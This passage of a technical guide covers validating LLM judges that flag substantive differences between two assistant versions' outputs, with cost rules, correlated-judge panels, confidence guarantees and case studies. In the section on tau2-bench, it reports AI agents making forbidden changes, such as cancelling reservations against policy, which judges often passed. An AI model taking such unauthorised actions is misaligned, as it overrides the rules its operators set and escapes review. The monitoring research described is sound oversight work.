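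These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Grayzel's 200 test proofs came from only 30 problems, so Grayzel repeated the comparisons by resampling whole problems. The shop calculates the two rates separately, so it can avoid the issue by using each customer question for at most one substantive edit and one superficial edit.

A test of this size can identify a poor judge but may not reliably rank two good ones. On Grayzel's 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people slightly more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash did (87.5% against 86.0%). On the full set of 1,000, DeepSeek agreed with people more often (87.3% against 84.2%).

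### Combining real and edited pairs

Edited pairs give a closer estimate of the capture rate, but the estimate depends on the mix of edits. Suppose the shop tests 40 substantive edits of each of three kinds.

| Kind of difference | Edited pairs escalated | Share of the 12 real differences |
|---|---|---|
| Amount or time limit | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 7 of 12 |
| Condition | 34 of 40 (85%) | 4 of 12 |
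| Firmness of a promise | 24 of 40 (60%) | 1 of 12 |

The judge caught 97 of the 120 edits, or 81%. But the shop chose equal numbers of each kind, and real differences are mostly about amounts and time limits. Weighting each capture rate *c*_k by the share *w*_k of real differences of that kind gives

capture rate = Σ *w*_k *c*_k = (7/12 × 0.975) + (4/12 × 0.85) + (1/12 × 0.60) ≈ 90%

Twelve real differences give only rough weights. If three of them had concerned firmness and five had concerned amounts, the weighted figure would be 84%. The shop should therefore report the rate for each kind of difference as well as the weighted figure. The random sample contains many superficial pairs, so the shop can use 14 out of 276 as the rate of spurious escalation without making any edits.

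The two rates also let the shop estimate the base rate in a later batch. If the judge escalates a share *e* of all pairs, captures a share *c* of substantive differences and wrongly escalates a share *f* of superficial ones, then

base rate = (*e* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which is also used for medical screening tests. If the judge escalates 10% of a batch, with *c* at 90% and *f* at 5%, the estimated base rate is 5.9%, excluding disputed pairs. The estimate is sensitive to *f*. At 14 out of 276, the interval for *f* runs from 3.0% to 8.3%, and the estimated base rate falls from about 8% to about 2% across that range.

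Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten pairs of each class first and then dividing the remaining labels according to the judge's error rates. With the rates above, their formula gives about six superficial pairs for every substantive one. That division suits estimating the base rate, but measuring the capture rate requires more substantive pairs than that.

The correction works even if the test set and the real batch have different base rates, as long as the judge's capture and spurious-escalation rates are the same in both. Arawjo instead uses prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's average error from a labelled sample and subtracts it. The sample must be random, so the method suits the shop's 300 random pairs but not its edited ones. Some correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, uncorrected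 scores were most likely to produce a false finding when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, for most agreement measures.

### Auditing the pairs that were not escalated

Missed escalations stay hidden unless someone also reads some of the pairs the judge did not escalate. Edited pairs can't replace this audit, because they test only the kinds of difference the shop thought of.

Suppose the judge escalates 560 of the 5,000 pairs and leaves 4,440. Of the 300 random pairs that people have already labelled, 265 are among those 4,440, so 35 more random pairs bring the audit to 300. If it finds no misses, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of missed differences is

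1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

A quick approximation is 3/*n*, which here gives 1%. The upper end of a two-sided interval would be 1.2%.

A limit of 1% on 4,440 pairs allows for up to 44 missed differences. If staff confirm 190 substantive differences among the escalated pairs, the judge may have caught as few as 190 of 234, or 81%. If they confirm only 50, it might have caught as few as 50 of 94, or 53%. The shop should convert the limit into a number of pairs and compare it with the number caught.

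A team can also audit a larger share of risky pairs, such as those where only one answer contains "usually", if it weights the results to account for this. If staff read 100 of 400 risky pairs, each miss they find counts as four.

### What to record

A later test is comparable only if the shop has kept the materials from the first. It needs to store:

- the rule and random seed that selected the pairs, with the customer questions and both full answers
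- the exact versions and settings of both assistants
- the criterion, each person's labels and any reasons they gave
- each edit's original text, edited text, intended kind and check results
- the judge's exact version, provider, prompt, settings and raw replies
- the order of the answers, and the rule for UNCLEAR or unreadable verdicts
- the code that calculates the results

The provider matters because several companies may host the same open model. Grayzel's requests to DeepSeek went to ten providers, and DeepSeek's agreement with people varied more between runs than did the agreement of a judge served almost entirely by one provider. The routing may not have caused the variation, but Grayzel recommends using the same provider throughout and logging it.

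| What changes | What the shop can reuse | What it must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Judge or its prompt | Pairs and labels | Judge's verdicts and the audit |
| Either assistant | Criterion and edited pairs | Random pairs, their labels and the audit |
| Criterion | Texts of the pairs | All labels, the judge's verdicts and the audit |

If the shop keeps adjusting the prompt to improve the result on the same pairs, the result will overstate how well the judge performs. Arawjo notes that judging tools rarely separate the data for adjusting a judge from the data for validating it. The shop should use different pairs to revise the prompt.

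### An example report for the refund case

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose which of 5,000 pairs of answers from assistant versions 4 and 5 staff should read |
| Criterion | Refund criterion, version 3, with amounts matching to the penny |
| Judge | Fixed model version and provider, prompt version 7, temperature 0, both orders |
| Escalation rule | Escalate DIFFERENT, UNCLEAR, unreadable replies and verdicts that change with the order |
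| Labels | Three people, without access to the judge's verdicts |
| Real differences caught | 12 of 12 (exact 95% interval 73.5% to 100%) |
| Edited amounts and time limits caught | 39 of 40, or 97.5% (87.1% to 99.6%) |
| Edited conditions caught | 34 of 40, or 85.0% (70.9% to 92.9%) |
| Edited promises caught | 24 of 40, or 60.0% (44.6% to 73.7%) |
| Capture rate weighted by real differences | About 90%, with rough weights |
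| Real superficial pairs escalated | 14 of 276, or 5.1% (3.0% to 8.3%) |
| Superficial edits escalated | 9 of 120, or 7.5% (4.0% to 13.6%) |
| Disputed pairs | 20 (12 real and 8 edited), of which the judge escalated 14 |
| Audit of non-escalated pairs | No misses in 300, so fewer than about 44 among 4,440 (one-sided 95% limit) |
| Decision | Use the judge, and have a program also escalate pairs where only one answer contains "may" or "usually" |
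| Next test | Before any change to the judge, its prompt, the criterion or either assistant |

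## Choosing when to escalate

Which pairs a person should read depends on the judge's error rates, how rare substantive differences are, how much a review costs and how much harm a missed difference does.

### Ten thousand pairs

Suppose, for illustration, that a company compares 10,000 pairs of outputs, and 200 of them (2%) differ in substance. Its judge has a capture rate *c* of 0.319 and a spurious rate *f* (the share of superficial differences it escalates) of 0.055, the averages for the seven judges that Chen and colleagues tested ("How judges respond to small changes in longer text"). A real company would have to measure its own judge's rates ("Testing a judge on your own outputs").

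| | Differ in substance | Differ only superficially | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Escalated** | 64 | 539 | 603 |
| **Not escalated** | 136 | 9,261 | 9,397 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 603 pairs that reviewers read, 64 differ in substance. Precision is therefore about 11%, and reviewers read nine or ten pairs for each substantive difference they find. Of the 9,397 pairs that nobody reads, 136 differ in substance, or 1.45%. The judge's verdict thus raises the probability of a substantive difference from 2% to about 11% for the pairs reviewers read and lowers it to 1.45% for the rest.

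The same judge gives very different results at other base rates.

| Base rate | Caught | Missed | Spurious | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 16 | 34 | 547 | 2.8% |
| 2% | 64 | 136 | 539 | 10.6% |
| 10% | 319 | 681 | 495 | 39.2% |
| 20% | 638 | 1,362 | 440 | 59.2% |
| 50% | 1,595 | 3,405 | 275 | 85.3% |

A company that tested this judge on equal numbers of substantive and superficial edits would measure a precision of 85%, but in use it would find that almost nine in ten escalations were spurious.

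Raising the capture rate can lift precision only to 27%, because a judge that caught all 200 differences would still make the 539 spurious escalations. When real differences are rare, the reviewers' workload depends almost entirely on *f*. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter that sends 500 legitimate messages a day to analysts at a spurious rate of 1%. At 1.5%, it would send 750, a change that a test on a balanced set would hardly show.

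### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a pair differs in substance, *K* the cost of a review and *M* the cost of a miss. If nobody reads the pair, the expected loss is *pM*. If someone reads it, and a review always finds the difference in time to prevent the loss, the cost is *K*. The company should therefore escalate when *K* is less than *pM*, or

*p* > *K* / *M*

If a review costs $5 and a miss costs $500, the threshold is 1%. In the example, the escalated pairs are well above it at 11%, but the other pairs are above it too, at 1.45%. By this rule, the company should review everything and ignore the judge. The totals confirm this:

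| Policy | Cost of reviews | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Review what the judge escalates | $3,000 | $68,100 | $71,100 |
| Review everything | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

The judge's verdict can change the decision only if the threshold lies between 1.45% and 10.6%. If a review costs $5, the threshold is in that range when a miss costs between about $47 and $345. If a miss costs less than that, even the escalated pairs aren't worth reviewing, and if it costs more, all pairs are worth reviewing.

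The base rate also matters. If it is 0.5%, the probability of a substantive difference is 0.36% for pairs the judge doesn't escalate and 2.8% for pairs it does, so the 1% threshold falls between them. Following the judge would then cost about $19,800, compared with $25,000 for reviewing nothing and $50,000 for reviewing everything.

Reviewers also overlook real differences. If they find only 60% of them, the threshold rises to 5 / (0.6 × 500), or 1.67%, and the pairs at 1.45% are no longer worth reading. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a team with a limited review budget should rank outputs by risk together with how much damage an error would do, what the review costs and whether a reviewer could fix the problem. In its benchmark, this ranking and one based on risk alone nearly tied on one measure, and the fuller ranking's advantage on another depended on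 assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 2% of the pairs given a probability of 2% really differ. The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities because it compares them with a fixed threshold. If a judge assigns 0.5% to pairs whose true probability is 2%, the company would skip reviewing them, saving $5 per pair but losing an average of $10.

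The probabilities that judges report are often very inaccurate. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compared GPT-4-turbo's confidence in its preferences with how often people agreed with them. On one set of chatbot answers, the average gap was about 22 percentage points, mostly from overconfidence, and asking the model to state its confidence in words was no better. Raw scores have the same problem. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated the severity of failures in 2,904 coding-agent records on a scale from 1 to 10, and some models were consistently harsher than others.

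A company can get usable probabilities by labelling a random sample of pairs and recording how many really differ at each score or verdict. If it uses a balanced test set instead, it has to adjust for the base rate. When the judge in the example escalates a pair, the chance of a real difference is 85% in a balanced set but 11% in the actual batch.

Calibration isn't enough, though. In the example, a judge that gave every pair a probability of 2% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which pairs to escalate. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) therefore relies mainly on measures such as the Brier score, which also penalise a judge for failing to tell cases apart.

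### Three judges instead of one

A company could ask three judges and escalate either when all three label a difference substantive or when at least one does. If each judge has the same error rates as before and errs independently of the others, all three catch a substantive difference with probability *c*³, and at least one catches it with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)³. Replacing *c* with *f* gives the probabilities of a spurious escalation. The costs below include reviews and misses but not the calls to the judges.

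| Escalate if | Caught | Spurious | Precision | Cost at $5 and $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only judge objects | 64 | 539 | 11% | $71,100 |
| All three object | 6 or 7 | 2 | 80% | $96,800 |
| At least two object | 48 | 86 | 36% | $76,600 |
| At least one objects | 137 | 1,530 | 8% | $39,900 |

When a miss costs a hundred times as much as a review, precision is a poor target for an escalation rule. The most precise rule has the highest total cost because it misses nearly every pair that needs review. Total cost is lowest under the least precise rule, which is even cheaper than reviewing every pair.

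*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET centre at the National University of Singapore, recommends treating an output as suspect if even a few judges object. The judges it tested tended to approve outputs whether or not they were correct. This rule worked much better than majority voting, which helped only slightly.

A split vote is a reason to escalate. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) had a judge vote three times on whether two requests to an AI would lead to the same edit, a task close to direct comparison. A person checked 100 of the results and agreed with 95% of the unanimous verdicts but only two of the four that split two to one. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but reading them would have taken little time.

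### Why correlated judges add less

Real judges often make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, their votes contain about as much information as this number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using different providers didn't help, as the correlation was lower, at 0.42, among three Gemini models.

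In a simple model of how this affects the panel of three, all three judges give the same verdict in a share *ρ* of cases, as if they were one judge, and vote independently in the rest.

| Escalate if | Caught, independent | Spurious, independent | Caught, *ρ* = 0.56 | Spurious, *ρ* = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three object | 6 or 7 | 2 | 39 | 303 |
| At least two object | 48 | 86 | 57 | 340 |
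| At least one objects | 137 | 1,530 | 96 | 975 |

Requiring unanimity now gives a precision of 11%, the same as a single judge. Escalating on any objection still catches more than a single judge, but it costs about $57,400, so reviewing everything is again cheaper. Repeated calls to one judge can be even more correlated. At a correlation of 0.95, within the range that Yang and colleagues found for Qwen3 judges, requiring three calls to agree would reduce spurious escalations only from 539 to 512.

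Larger panels have the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another, which is also what entailment methods are used to decide. The correct label for each item was the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and the panel was barely more accurate than its best member (72.0% versus 71.8%). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli found that shared difficulty explained little of this shortfall, although some of the items divide people too.

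Judges with different abilities may share fewer errors. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight one averaged 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number, which measures how much independent information a panel has, from 1.88 to 3.83. Majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% on the same pairs. Weak judges can add independence while still lowering accuracy.

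### How MagicSchool reduced its false alarms

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools and uses judges to find answers that suggest a product needs changing. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 of these judges, each looking for one kind of failure, such as flattery, factual error or a mishandled student crisis. The judges score answers separately and after the fact, and a different system moderates conversations as they happen.

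Over six months, the judges made 2.5 million evaluations and flagged 140,000 failures. A second judge re-examined every flag and failed to corroborate 94% of them. Analysts clearly couldn't rely on the flags, although 94% isn't a measured rate of false alarms because the second judge could have been wrong too.

In one incident, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, and the share of answers that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a single day. Flags would have risen from 30 to 890 per 1,000 answers. Staff had to investigate to confirm that the drop came from the change in the judge rather than a change in the answers.

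The company made three changes:

- **Repeated calls.** For 16 of the 21 judges, an answer now fails only if three to five calls to the same model all fail it. The calls stop at the first pass, so most answers need only about one. The system records split verdicts but doesn't send them to the main queue.
- **A model for each task.** The team chose among Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for each judge. Sonnet did best on many questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on structure and mathematics.
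- **Softer criteria.** Depending on the judge, the new criteria require a failure to be unambiguous or to dominate the answer, or they tell the judge to assess the answer as a whole instead of failing it on any one item in a checklist.

Under the old flattery criterion, for example, an answer could fail for three phrases of praise, even if it also corrected the student's work. An answer now fails only if it has at least five such phrases and the praise is obvious on a careful first reading and crowds out the teaching.

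To measure the effect, the team used 2,482 invented requests, with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Invented severe failures caught, range across judges | 73.3% to 100% | 100% |

False alarms fell by 99%, and the number of confirmed failures rose. Rohlfs and colleagues did not test each change separately, but their records suggest that the change in criteria was the main cause. For three of the judges, they first increased the number of calls from one to three without changing the criteria, and flags fell by only about 40%. If the calls had been independent, nearly all of the flags would have disappeared. In the simple model above, a 40% drop corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6.

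The improvement in precision is too large to be an artefact, but precision in real use may differ from 49%. The team chose the final settings using the same 2,482 cases. It also checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules, but read all the later ones. It had stopped using random samples of real conversations because true failures were too rare in them, and the same judges would be less precise at a lower base rate. Five other judges, which check whether answers follow long sets of instructions, still flagged between 2% and 21% of the cases, and the company left them out of the new set-up.

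### Why catching every severe case doesn't rule out subtle misses

The severe set contains 570 invented failures, with 12 to 79 for each judge. The team meant each one to be unmistakable and dropped any that people considered borderline or that people and models disagreed about. The team also used the set to choose the final settings and, for the most critical judges, rejected any setting that missed a case. A perfect score shows that the softer criteria still catch blatant failures, but not whether they catch subtle ones, because the set has none. As in the shop's own test, 12 out of 12 is weak evidence even about blatant failures.

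The other set also doesn't measure how many failures the judges missed, because people checked only the answers the judges flagged. Of the 43 confirmed failures, 30 were malformed or cut-off answers, which are among the easier failures to recognise.

Two of the changes could also make subtle misses more likely. Under the new criteria, some judges pass a failure that affects only one part of an answer, and an answer that fails four of its five calls stays out of the main queue. This may suit a company looking for product faults that recur across millions of messages, but it would not suit the shop, because those judges could pass a long answer in which one sentence changes "delivery" to "purchase".

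### Accepting only confident verdicts

Jung and colleagues take a different approach, in which the system accepts a judge's verdict only if its confidence is high enough, with a statistical guarantee on how often people would agree. The user chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement, *α*, and the acceptable chance, *δ*, that the guarantee fails. The method then sets the confidence threshold:

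1. People label a calibration set, which had 500 items in the main tests.
2. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each item.
3. Starting from a very high threshold, a program counts how often people disagree with the verdicts above it.
4. From that count, it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, which holds with probability 1 − *δ*.
5. It lowers the threshold in steps and stops before the limit exceeds *α*.

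If *α* and *δ* are both 10% and 100 verdicts are above the threshold, at most five disagreements are acceptable. The observed rate has to be well below 10% because the rate in a sample of 100 could be lower than the true rate by chance.

In Jung and colleagues' system, a pair goes to a stronger, more expensive judge when the first isn't confident enough. If no judge is confident enough, the system abstains, and the pair can go to a person. The judges' own probabilities were overconfident, so the researchers measured confidence by prompting the model several times, each time with a different set of example judgments from people, and averaging the probabilities it gave. This roughly halved the average gap between GPT-4-turbo's confidence and how often it agreed with people.

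On conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it judged every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, the new method met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data, as expected with *δ* at 10%. It accepted verdicts on 63.2% of the pairs, leaving more than a third for a person to read. A threshold for GPT-4 chosen to meet the target on the calibration set, with no margin for chance, succeeded in only 54.4% of splits.

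Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, accept more verdicts in exchange for a weaker guarantee. They ask the judge in both orders, average the two probabilities and accept the verdict if the average is far enough from 50%. The threshold must satisfy

errors − *α* × accepted verdicts ≤ −1

With *α* at 10% and 100 accepted verdicts, this allows nine errors instead of five. The error rate then stays below 10% on average over many possible calibration sets, whereas Jung and colleagues' guarantee holds with 90% probability for the set the user has. At a 10% limit, *SCOPE* accepted between 25% and 54% of verdicts on one benchmark, depending on the judge, and between 59% and 98% on another. The method needs the judge's token probabilities.

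*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a step before a person gets involved. A judge with low confidence searches the web and tries again, with a second threshold for the new verdict. The shop could give its judge the returns policy at this point. The proof covers thresholds fixed in advance. Searching many pairs of thresholds for the best one requires a stricter correction, which the paper also tests. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends guarantees of this kind to more than two candidates.

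Most of these tests concern preferences and leave out ties, but for a judge of substantive differences, the equivalent of a tie is the most common case. On one of Jung and colleagues' datasets that did include ties, GPT-4 agreed with people only 63.2% of the time when it judged every pair. With a target of 80% agreement, their method accepted its verdicts on 42.6% of the pairs. The shop can apply the same method to SAME and DIFFERENT, but it can't assume the method will accept as many verdicts as in the tests without ties.

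### A guarantee that a useless judge can meet

When substantive differences are rare, a guarantee of overall agreement has the same weakness as overall accuracy. In the batch of 10,000, a judge that confidently answered SAME every time would meet a 95% agreement target while missing all 200 differences.

The company could set a separate limit on errors among SAME verdicts, since nobody reads those. For a 1% limit with *δ* at 10%, it would need at least 230 labelled SAME verdicts with no errors. This would not help at a base rate of 0.5%, because the judge that always answers SAME would then have an error rate of only 0.5%.

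Limiting the share of substantive differences missed avoids this problem. *ConformalGuard* uses a method of this type to limit the spurious rate, and it also works for misses. Suppose the company has 19 labelled pairs that differ in substance, and the judge scores how much each pair differs. The company then escalates every new pair that scores at least as high as the lowest of the 19. If a new substantive pair is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 20 scores, the chance that it scores below the other 19 and is missed is at most 1 in 20. If the always-SAME judge gave every pair the same score, the company would have to escalate every pair, and no substantive difference would be missed.

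### What happens when the data shift

All these guarantees assume that the calibration pairs and the future pairs come from the same source and differ only by chance. They also hold only on average, so they could fail for one kind of difference, such as removed hedges.

A change in the base rate alone can break a guarantee about what share of unescalated pairs differ in substance. In the example, 1.45% of them do. If the base rate rose from 2% to 10%, that figure would rise to 7.4%, even with the judge's capture and spurious rates unchanged. A guarantee to keep it below 2% would then fail, and the failure would be hard to notice because the share of pairs escalated would rise only from 6.0% to 8.1%.

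Jung and colleagues tested a milder shift by calibrating on conversations with one group of models and testing on conversations with other models. The method still met its target in more than 90% of splits, but at a target of 85% it accepted 55.4% of verdicts, down from 63.2%. This is encouraging for a company that changes models, although all the conversations came from the same website. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work in which guarantees failed on shifted data unless researchers verified them again.

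This can happen even when the questions stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a new model can answer identical prompts in a different style, and the judge may respond to that style differently. If the new assistant dropped hedges more often, the shop's judge might miss more differences while remaining just as confident. The shop can also use the fresh sample it labels after changing its assistant for recalibration, and until then it should send more pairs to people. It could also set separate thresholds for groups such as refund amounts and delivery times, if it has enough labelled pairs in each.

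### Estimating the base rate from the flagged share

The cost rule and the precision both depend on the base rate *b*, which a company rarely knows. The correction from Lee and colleagues estimates it from the share *e* of pairs that the judge escalates. It comes from solving *e* = *bc* + (1 − *b*)*f* for *b*:

*b* = (*e* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In the example, the judge escalates 6.03% of the pairs, three times the true share of substantive differences. The correction gives (0.0603 − 0.055) / (0.319 − 0.055), or 2%, which matches the true share only because the error rates are exactly right. The next table shows the estimate when the company's figure for one of these rates is slightly off.

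| Capture rate used | Spurious rate used | Estimated base rate | Estimated pairs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.319 (correct) | 0.055 (correct) | 2.0% | 200 |
| 0.319 | 0.050 | 3.8% | 382 |
| 0.319 | 0.060 | 0.1% | 11 |
| 0.319 | 0.065 | Below zero | None |
| 0.400 | 0.055 | 1.5% | 153 |

An error of half a percentage point in the spurious rate nearly doubles the estimate or almost eliminates it. An error of eight points in the capture rate has a smaller effect, because the capture rate applies to only 200 pairs and the spurious rate to 9,800. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about rare violations of content rules. The problem is worse when the judge's capture and spurious rates are close, because the formula divides by the difference between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*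 (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge's classifications of 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. In the labelled sample, the judge wrongly called three of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, a spurious rate of 3.2%. With so few errors, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 9%. When the judge called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the formula gave a negative number, which the researchers reported as zero. Their intervals also accounted for the uncertainty in both error rates, and any company using the correction should do the same.

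A low escalation rate doesn't show that differences are rare, because the judge may be missing them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of AI agents in commercial use that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. On one set of conversations it reported no failures at all, so the correction had no reported failures to use.

For the judge in the example, measuring the spurious rate to within half a percentage point would take about 8,000 labelled superficial pairs. Estimating the base rate of substantive differences would take much less labelling and wouldn't involve the judge. If people labelled 1,000 random pairs and found 20 substantive ones, the 95% interval would be 1.3% to 3.1%.

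## Differences that comparing outputs does not reveal

Even a judge that compared outputs perfectly would miss some problems, because identical outputs can come from systems that took different actions or made the same mistake. Other differences are visible but hard to evaluate, either because the judge can't work out their consequences or because both outputs are defensible.

| Problem | Example | What helps |
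|---|---|---|
| The difference is outside the text | Both replies promise a refund, but only one assistant issued it | Compare the actions and the database |
| Both outputs contain the same error | Both answers give last year's return period | Check some matching pairs against an independent source |
| The judge can't work out which details matter | Two answers apply the same discounts in a different order | Give the judge the correct answer, or run the calculation |
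| Both outputs are defensible | Two programs round prices at different stages | Settle the rule, or report the range of results |

### Actions that the reply does not show

Suppose a shop lets its AI assistant cancel orders. Two versions of the assistant reply "I've cancelled your order", but only one has changed the order database. A judge that reads only the replies can't detect the difference.

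*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measures how often a judge and a database check reach the same verdict. It uses tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated airline or retail customers under a written policy. Im ran each of 90 tasks three times with every combination of two agent models and four set-ups of safety checks, 2,160 conversations in all. The benchmark's scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with the correct ones. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and a log of the agent's actions, but did not see the policy or the correct outcome.

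The judge assessed each conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdicts agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. When the two disagreed, the judge was almost always more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the benchmark passed.

Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any of these verdicts. In 11, they confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. The table shows how judges with the full transcript handled these 11 conversations and the 55 that people considered entirely correct.

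| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| One-bit rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change when it had the policy, but it also marked 73% of the correct conversations as failures. The one-bit rule did much better without calling a model. It fails a conversation if the agent changed the database when the task didn't call for a change, or didn't change it when the task did.

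The rule's perfect score on forbidden changes is not very informative, however, because Im defined these cases as wrong decisions in which the agent made a change that the task didn't call for, which is what the rule detects. A fairer test is the 53 conversations in which people judged the agent's decision about changing data to be wrong for any reason. The rule caught 24 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the benchmark's scoring caught 40. In 25 of the 29 cases that the rule missed, the agent made an expected change, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

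Applying the rule also requires knowing in advance whether a change is right. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. That works for "Where is my parcel?", which should never change an order, but not for "Cancel my order", because the right action depends on whether that customer's order qualifies for cancellation.

These judges could see the agent's actions, so missing text doesn't explain all their errors. A judge that sees only the final reply would have even less information. The human labels also have limits. The two annotators, Im and a colleague, often disagreed about whether the agent had complied with the policy (a kappa of 0.31 before they resolved their differences).

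The shop can compare two versions of its assistant more easily, because it doesn't need to know the correct outcome to find a difference. It can start both versions from identical copies of the database, have a program list the changes each one makes, and ignore fields such as timestamps. If one version refunds £44.60 and the other £46.40, an exact match on the amounts fails, and the shop can escalate the pair whatever is in the replies.

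The program needs the complete log. In Im's experiment, a safety check read only the first 800 characters of each message when deciding whether to approve a change. One order's status began at character 950, so the check rejected a legitimate change five times and the system blocked that change. In the retail tasks, 59% of the agent's tool results were longer than 800 characters.

An AI can violate the policy and still leave the final database correct, for example by cancelling the right order without first checking the customer's identity. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final database was correct. Comparing two databases also can't reveal a forbidden refund that both versions issued.

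### Outputs that agree because they share an error

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority answer. Other systems run two programs and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. The Airbus A310 compared the outputs of two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the outputs differed by more than a set amount for too long. Some engineers also proposed testing software on huge numbers of inputs by assuming that any output two programs agreed on was correct.

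These methods work best if the programs fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. Knight and Leveson tested whether programs fail independently in a 1980s study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

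Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

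Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an entry test of 200 inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million further inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

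Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of all possible groups of three never failed. But much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Also, 27 of the 48 programs never failed on their own, including every program from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry test.

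Most of the remaining failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires a program to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. If the given radius is 3, the correct output is yes, but the faulty programs output no.

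The published average for groups of three is almost exactly what you would get if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and the other 30 got them right. On those inputs, a randomly chosen program would be wrong 38% of the time and a majority of three would be wrong 31% of the time. Voting therefore removes mistakes that only one program makes but does little about a misunderstanding that many programs share.

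Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test with 12 models, 224 contest problems, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They calculated how much of the possible benefit voting achieved:

effectiveness = (majority's reliability − members' average reliability) / (reliability expected under independence − members' average reliability)

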